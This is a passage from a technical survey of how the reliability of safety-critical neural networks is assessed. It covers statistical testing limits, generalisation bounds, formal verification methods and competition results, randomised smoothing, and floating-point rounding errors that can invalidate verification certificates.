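One shortcut for estimating a program's failure rate is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it brings less improvement.

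Faster tests help only if the system receives inputs rarely. With tests that last a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but more than a million years for one that receives ten a second, as a flight controller does.

The developers' track record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is only 11/12.

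### Bringing in other evidence

Most replies to the original argument accept that testing alone is not enough and supplement it. The claims an assessor can make depend on the system and the evidence. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that the original argument did not set a fixed limit for all software. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

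One possible addition is evidence from before the tests, such as a proof about part of the system. Bayesian statistics starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and an arbitrary one may make the conclusion too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor mainly has to give a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence after testing. For a clean record, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. Solving for the number of tests at confidence c gives

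n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the ordinary formula requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

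Strong prior evidence removes three quarters of the testing, but aviation needs it cut by a factor of many thousands. With the same 90% belief that the system is a hundred times better, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour still requires about 750 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years. If the prior belief is 95% or more, the formula requires no tests, and the claim then depends entirely on how the assessor justified that belief.

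Importance sampling lets testers simulate difficult scenes more often than they really occur. The testers then multiply each result by a weight, which is the scene's real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Suppose a child runs in front of a given car in fog once in 100,000 hours of driving. Then 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision support an upper limit of one collision per 1,000 encounters, or one per 100 million hours from this cause. Ordinary driving would take 300 million hours to support the same limit.

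The accuracy of the calculation depends on the estimate of 100,000 hours and the realism of the simulator, and it leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011 about cheap computer testing in general. Once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, they argued, doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging correctness become more important.

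Field data is realistic, but people bear the risk while it accumulates. A developer can limit that risk by deploying in stages. By the formula in the third premise, a fleet that has run for a million hours without a failure has a 99% chance of running for the next 10,000 without one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes confidence bootstrapping, a conservative Bayesian method for limiting risk in this way. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation. These methods can help decide whether a fleet should grow, but they can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before the first flight.

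Splitting the claim across several parts would give the largest gain if the parts failed independently, but separately written programs do not. Suppose three versions of a program each failed independently on one input in a million, and the system took a majority vote. Two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and a tester could check each version with 3 million tests. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

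Tests that are too short can also miss joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an assessor who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, rely on failures being independent in their obstacle detection design for driverless freight trains. The design has three subsystems with two channels each, and it falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors. Independence is hard to accept for cameras because low sun can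 blind all of them at once (a common-cause failure), and networks trained on similar images may overlook the same obstacles.

A better split pairs the network with a conventional safety monitor that is simple enough to have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) see advantages in evidence that a system is free of faults. If the network fails on one demand in 10,000, and the chance that the monitor contains any fault is one in 1,000, the pair fails on at most one demand in 10 million. This calculation still assumes independence, but only between the network's failures and the existence of a fault in the monitor, which is much easier to defend.

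### What the formula takes for granted

The failure-free formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that their results are independent, and that someone can reliably judge each result.

A covering array breaks the first assumption by design. If the pedestrian detector from the previous section passes 100 images for each of its nine tests, the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.33%. But suppose 90% of real encounters take place in the conditions of test 1, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 200 there and none elsewhere. Its real failure rate is then 0.45%, which is above that limit. Yet only 100 of the images come from those conditions, so the detector passes all 900 with probability 0.995^100, or 61%. With 900 random images from real driving, that chance would be below 2%. Weighting the nine results by how often their conditions occur would help,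 but there would still be no results for the other 72 combinations.

Video frames are not independent tests. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Salako and Muhammad calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises with the first failure-free tests, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This is because a long spell of easy conditions could also produce a long run without failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a similar effect when prior evidence is weak. More tests of the same kind cannot make up for missing evidence that conditions varied.

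When conditions change, old tests become less relevant or irrelevant. The morning tests of the runway network in the previous section could not support any claim about the afternoon, when the wing cast its shadow. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more fatality-free miles a car would need, after the 69 million in their example, if it moved to another city or its software was updated. If the assessor is 99% sure that the change makes the car no less safe, the car needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than in the original test. The new requirement can exceed the original because the assessor had strong direct evidence for the first version but has only a comparison to go on for the second. The same problem arises whenever developers retrain a network.

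Accurate checking of the answers matters more as the number of tests grows. People can check 3,000 answers by hand, but checking billions requires a program. If the program misses half of all failures at random, the true limit on the failure rate is twice the calculated one, and if it always misses one kind of failure, the tests give no limit for that kind. Salako and Muhammad describe a harder case, in which a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows. The assessor then has to work out what would have happened without braking.

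They also found that the result depends on whether the records distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In one of their examples, treating all failures alike greatly understated how much failure-free operation is needed to restore confidence after a single failure. Separating the two types raised the requirement about a thousandfold. If the assessor had initially allowed that one type might be impossible, no amount of failure-free operation was enough.

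### Bounds on generalisation

Generalisation is a network's ability to perform as well on new inputs as on its training examples. Draft EASA guidance, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), describes guaranteeing generalisation as the main challenge. EASA later made "generalisation guarantee" one of three subjects in a research project on how applicants could satisfy its guidance.

A generalisation bound says that, with probability at least 1 − a, the true error rate is no higher than the error rate on n training examples plus a margin. In the simplest version, training chooses one of H possible networks, and the margin is

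√[(ln H + ln(1/a)) / (2n)]

The term ln H is necessary because training uses the examples to choose the network. Among many candidates, some will fit the examples by luck, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once.

This makes the margin very large for large networks. AlexNet has about 60 million weights. If each takes 8 bits, H is 2 to the power of 480 million, and with AlexNet's 1.2 million training images the margin is about 12. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Even a network the size of ACAS Xu's, with 13,300 weights, would need about 370 million examples for a margin of one percentage point.

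More refined measures of a network's flexibility have a similar problem. Large networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels, so a bound that covers every possible setting of the weights must allow for weights that do this, even though training on real data usually finds weights that generalise far better. Some newer bounds depend on the particular trained weights and are much tighter, but the error rates they guarantee are still measured in percent, far above 10⁻⁹.

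It is usually better to test the finished network on examples that were not used in training. There is then only one candidate, so ln H is zero and the size of the network no longer affects the margin. With 10,000 random test images, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points. If the network makes no mistakes on them, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate.

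Developers can weaken this guarantee by reusing the test set. If they try 1,000 networks on it and keep the one with the best score, the margin grows to 2.2 points. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on the test set needs careful control for this reason. It also requires inputs in service to come from the distribution that the developers identified beforehand.

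### A certificate from random disturbances

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate that requires no access to a network's weights. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of input disturbances ε, such as certain amounts of glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl regard the choice of δ as a value judgement that engineers should not make alone.

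The developer then uses a tool called RoMA. It makes randomly disturbed copies of one input, within the range ε, and records the network's highest score for a wrong class on each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. From the fitted curve it calculates how likely a random disturbance is to push a wrong class's score past a chosen threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images with pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The network passes if this upper limit is no higher than δ.

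The certificate covers input robustness, not correctness. gRoMA starts only from inputs the network already classifies correctly, so a detector that misses one in ten pedestrians in undisturbed images could still get a perfect score on the other nine. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε.

RoMA uses the bell curve to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly in its sample, and this reliance is its main weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples are too few to check whether the curve still fits there. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks. In a test of language models with typing errors, it was wrong by at most 0.17 percentage points, even though the scores did not follow a bell curve. That error is small for failure rates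 of several per cent, but it is 1.7 million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails without a normal distribution, and that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system.

Their example is an emergency braking system with δ set at 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide this limit among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs, but they report no measured failure rate. Such a low limit would be impractical to certify because of the margin of error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. Shrinking the margin tenfold requires a hundred times as many inputs. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, compared with 4.6 billion tests under the failure-free formula. Testing that many images would take 73,000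 years at a million images a second. A margin of one percentage point requires only about 23,000 images, so the scheme is better suited to modest claims about robustness, where an outside body could repeat the test against the published δ and ε.

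## Proving properties of a network with formal methods

Random tests can put an upper bound on a network's failure rate, but they always leave some inputs untried. A proof can cover every input in a region, even though there are infinitely many, by treating the trained network as a fixed formula and working out which values the formula can take over that region.

### The question a verifier answers

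A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. The property to prove is:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in S

For an ACAS Xu network, the input set X could contain all situations where the intruder is beyond a certain distance, and the output set S all outputs where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Engineers have to define both sets exactly, which they can rarely do when the inputs are camera images.

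A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside S. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes stops without an answer.

A program that only samples inputs is not sound, however well it chooses them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such entry, SobolBox, which spreads sample points evenly over the inputs, searches around the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It reported at least 795 of 1,080 properties of two sentence classifiers as true. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 433 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other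 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's reports were wrong.

### Interval bounds

The main proof methods all work on a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 can each take any value from −1 to 1:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- y = h1 + h2

Suppose that safety requires y ≤ 2. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number with a range. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This proves that y ≤ 4, but it doesn't show whether y ≤ 2.

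The bound is too high because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both sums using the same inputs. The activation h1 reaches 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, while h2 reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so no input makes both activations reach 2.

Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical for any network that can be run. But the ranges tend to widen at every layer, and for a deep network they often become too wide to be useful. A loose bound is sometimes enough, though. Kwiatkowska and Zhang ask whether their four-unit network, described in the first section, always scores the first class at least as high as the second. Its outputs are z3 and −2·z3 − z4, and ReLU keeps z3 and z4 from being negative. The first output is therefore at least zero and the second is at most zero, which proves the property.

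### Linear relaxation

A better method tracks how each activation depends on the inputs. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that a unit's sum z can take. If l is at least zero, the unit is always active and h = z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always inactive and h = 0. Only a unit whose range includes both positive and negative values, called an unstable unit, needs an approximation.

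The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line from its value at l to its value at u never goes below it, which gives the upper bound

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for both units. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with plain ranges. The remaining error comes from the straight line. For instance, when both inputs are 1, z2 and h2 are both 0, but the line's upper bound on h2 is 1.

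Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound h ≥ αz, but some choices give a much tighter bound on y than others. Setting α to 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2·x1, and 2·x1 can be as low as −2. Setting α to 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum.

CROWN applies this idea to whole networks, combining the lines layer by layer until it has bounds on the output in terms of the inputs. Its successor α-CROWN also adjusts the values of α by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. To draw the lines for a layer, CROWN needs the ranges of that layer's sums, and finding them takes a pass back through all the earlier layers. The amount of computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, though graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic quickly.

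Errors still build up with depth. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network, one unit in the second layer adds the previous layer's first activation to three times its second activation. Over the same range of inputs, this sum never exceeds 6, but relaxation gives an upper bound of 7 and intervals give 8.

Part of the error arises because these methods approximate each unit separately. Semidefinite programming can also model products of pairs of activations, but it takes much more computation. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, reports a stricter version whose bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often exact. Making such methods work at practical scale is still a research problem.

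### Branch and bound

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are both sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks by dividing a problem whenever the bound is too loose. In the example, a proof that y ≤ 2 can begin by splitting on whether h1 is active:

1. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y ≤ (z2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This case is finished, and h2 does not need a split.
2. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 and y ≤ z1 + (z2 + 2)/2. This bound still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1, so the case needs another split:
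   - If z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1 ≤ 2.
   - If z2 ≥ 0, then y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

So y ≤ 2 for every allowed input. The limit is exact, because when x1 = 1, y = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2 for every allowed x2. If safety had required y ≤ 1.5, the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would be a counterexample.

A network with k unstable units has up to 2^k cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so it could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these because many units are stable over a given input region and many branches end early. Splitting first on the units that will improve the bounds most also helps, and verifiers use quick estimates to choose them.

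A verifier can also split the inputs. Splitting the range of x2 at zero lowers the relaxation's limit on y from 3 to about 2.67, and smaller pieces bring it closer to 2. The limit never reaches 2, because z2 can still have either sign in any piece that includes the corner where both inputs are 1. Splitting inputs would therefore prove y ≤ 2.01 but not y ≤ 2. The method works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image with thousands of pixel values has too many inputs to split. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on smaller problems and units on larger ones.

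### Exact solvers

Exact solvers describe the network without approximation and leave the search to general-purpose software. Mixed-integer linear programming finds the best solution to a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable δ, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These conditions force h to equal z when δ = 1, and to equal 0 when δ = 0. In the example, the solver would find that the maximum of y is 2.

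Such a solver usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the last two conditions become h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2 − 2δ. Adding them gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the straight-line bound from the relaxation. The solver then branches on δ to make the result exact, so it is another form of branch and bound. Tighter values of l and u reduce the work considerably. MIPVerify, for example, starts with interval bounds and calculates tighter ones only where they can help.

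Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines logic with arithmetic. An SMT solver takes a description of the network together with the opposite of the desired property, here y > 2, and looks for values that satisfy both. If none exist, the property holds.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, by letting a unit's input z and output h violate the ReLU rule at first. It then repairs the violations one at a time. If the same unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. It often finishes without splitting on most units.

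Exact solvers are complete, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units, and each step takes more computation than a pass of bound propagation. α,β-CROWN therefore uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. For larger ones, it combines relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

### Why some problems stay hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and being NP-complete means that a fast method for all such verification problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No such method is known, and most computer scientists think that none exists.

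The proof has two parts. The first shows that a counterexample is quick to check. Given a list of which units are active, we can treat the network as linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

The other part turns logic puzzles known as 3-SAT into networks. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only if p and q are 0 and r is 1. The unit max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such unit per clause, so the total is zero exactly when every clause is true.

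The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. To exclude them, the network calculates max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden units, and a verifier that can decide whether both totals can be zero at once can also solve the puzzle.

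NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Kaulen and colleagues included 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, in the 2025 competition, and three tools solved all of them within the time limits.

### From Reluplex to today's tools

In 2017, Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. Katz and colleagues tested it on ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts did not finish.

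Checking the same properties is now routine. The 2025 competition had 186 problems, covering four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, nnenum, solved several in less than two seconds without a graphics processor.

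VNN-COMP, the competition that supplied these results, held its seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026. The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud computers, using networks and properties in standard formats (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, which strongly discouraged guessing.

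α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. All 124 unsolved problems concerned image classifiers. The 1,080 problems from the two small sentence classifiers inflate the overall success rate of 95%. In an additional part with more unusual networks, α,β-CROWN solved 606 of 749 problems.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
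|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on advisory scores over ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of aircraft parts' remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Sensible response to changed sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after tiny changes to the pixels | 125 of 200 |
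| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after small changes to the pixels | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same class after small changes to the pixels | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | Same class after changes to the chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

Published size limits for verification conflict because the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. It failed on more than a third of the transformer problems, although the designers had made these networks unusually shallow and narrow. Transformers multiply activations together and use functions other than ReLU, which makes tight bounds harder to find. For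 the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the designers also removed images that simple relaxation could settle, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

Two networks can behave identically while one is much harder to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter can create such a pair by rewriting a network so that it has more unstable units but computes the same function. α,β-CROWN solved only 171 of 220 problems in a set made from ACAS Xu and small image networks, which included some of the original, unmodified problems.

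No problem in the competition involved a large language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but they receive lists of 30 numbers that a separate language model calculated from the text. The proofs cover only the classifier, and only for inputs inside the boxes that the designers drew around each sentence's rewordings.

Some designers make vision problems manageable by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one example, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings, so only four inputs vary. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems of this type. The proofs apply to every image the generator can produce within the given input ranges, but real cameras may produce others.

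### Networks in a control loop

A proof about a network alone covers only a single moment. A collision-avoidance system gives a series of advisories, and each one changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. To prove that the whole flight is safe, a verifier starts with a set of possible positions and calculates a set that contains every position the aircraft could reach by the next decision. It passes this set through the network to find the possible advisories, then repeats the process.

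In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied formal verification to the five ACAS Xu networks used when both aircraft are at the same altitude. They designed ten encounters, most with the intruder approaching from the side, and had the networks choose an advisory every two seconds. Two tools proved that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart in all ten. For seven of these encounters, an earlier method based on intervals had verified only 75% of the starting region. The researchers assume that both aircraft fly at constant speed, and they do not claim that the ten encounters cover everything that could happen.

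The ARCH competition compares tools on such loops every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools attempted 12 systems, including a quadrotor, a car's cruise control and a docking spacecraft. Some systems had several controllers or starting conditions, making 23 problems. Between them, the tools proved 14 and refuted 7.

The other two remain open. One is a cart balancing a pole, which makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so approximation errors can build up over many steps. A tool called CORA verified it only for a starting region 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume. The other is the spacecraft, whose speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and the tools handle the formula for that limit badly. Simulations suggest that its controller is safe, but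 the set of possible positions that CORA computed grew too large to prove it.

These networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 systems as in 2025 and got essentially the same results, although one tool had become much faster. Running times varied widely even where several tools succeeded. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting region into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour.

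VerticalCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories, was among the 12. Its aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot responds to advisories with average acceleration, the system meets this requirement at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but not at 25.5 or 28.5. With the worst allowed response, it succeeds only at 19.5, so the proof depends heavily on how the pilot responds. Even after a breach, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so it is not yet a near-collision.

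The way a network is trained can make its properties much easier to prove. The competition included two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Certificates for single inputs

For image classifiers, the property is usually local robustness, which is input robustness around a single image x. If y is the correct class and ε limits how much each pixel can change, the verifier tries to prove for every other class j that

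f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ within ε of x

If the proof succeeds for an image and a limit ε, no change to the image within ε can alter the network's answer, even one an attacker chooses. The largest ε for which this holds is the image's maximal safe radius. A proof at some ε shows that the radius is at least ε, and a counterexample shows that it is smaller.

The certificate covers only this image and its close neighbours. Developers often report the share of test images they can certify, but that share is a test result and doesn't prove anything about new images. A new image in service also has no label, so a verifier could check only that the network's answer is stable around that image, not that the answer is correct.

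The certified changes are often tiny. In the vision transformer problems, each pixel value could change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Another set of problems in the 2025 competition concerned a moving indoor camera, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100. The movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a car shakes.

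Even small pixel changes can make some networks misclassify an image. The competition included traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save memory. α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 problems for these classifiers and found counterexamples in 43, including at least seven of the nine that used the smallest pixel change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give certificates for networks that are too large for the other methods. It uses the network f to build a new classifier g, rather than analysing f itself. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

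Let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than t standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

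If an image moves by a distance d, its cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance but still overlaps the old cloud. The proof uses this overlap to limit how much the probability of the original answer can fall. At worst, the probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates it with the failure-free formula from the previous section. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, R is about 0.95. In a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, this allows every value to change at once by about four of the 255 brightness steps. In the much larger images that VGG-16 uses, it allows every value to change by less than one step.

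The certificate applies to g, not f, so the developer must install g and run the network many times for each decision, which may be too slow for a vehicle. The noise also tends to lower accuracy, so developers usually train f on noisy images. Because the method relies on sampling, its certificate holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

Levy and Perl's certificate, described in the previous section, also uses random disturbances, but it only estimates how often they change the network's answer. Smoothing instead guarantees, at the chosen confidence, that no disturbance within R changes g's answer, even one chosen by an attacker.

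## What a proof leaves unproved

The worked example in the previous section proved that a small network's output never exceeds 2. That proof is about a formula, but an aircraft or a drug pump runs a program that approximates the formula on a particular processor, inside a larger machine. The conclusion can fail there even if the proof is correct.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat weights and activations as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and they round after each operation. The 32-bit format, the usual default for networks, can hold 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A processor that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gets 16,777,216, and if it then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of 1. Subtracting first gives 1, so the order of operations can change the result.

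Rounding can break even simple properties. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), should never fall as x rises. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

Such tiny errors change a classifier's answer only when two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for these cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took images that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust and darkened each one until it could only just be certified. They then looked for an allowed change that left the top scores nearly tied, and altered the pixels by random amounts below a millionth to see whether rounding would change the answer. They tried 32 images from each of two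 datasets on five implementations of the same calculation, and found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases.

The search deliberately went to the edge of what the verifier accepts, so its result is not an error rate for ordinary certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a better idea of the ordinary risk by attacking a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input moves. It certifies an input if every gap is larger than L·ε. L is usually an overestimate, which leaves some spare margin to absorb rounding errors. Murray still found false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers, but they were for values of ε between about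 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. At the usual values, from 0.14 to 0.3, Murray found no false certificate for any test image.

Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray took a classifier of handwritten digits, added a million to every unit in its last hidden layer, and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, at least 24 of them falsely. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the same trick produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

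In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently on different computers. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They used this difference to switch a digit classifier between right and wrong answers, making it 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. The outputs of other networks depended on the order of additions, which varies with the processor, the software library and even the number of images processed at once. On a graphics processor, one network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them ten at a time. Every verifier in the study wrongly certified two of the five networks, although one of those two never misbehaved in the eight environments tested.

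Rounding is therefore a small risk for an honestly trained 32-bit network that passes its checks by a wide margin, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. The risk also grows at lower numerical precision. Murray found false certificates for the normally trained networks at values of ε thousands of times larger in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit.

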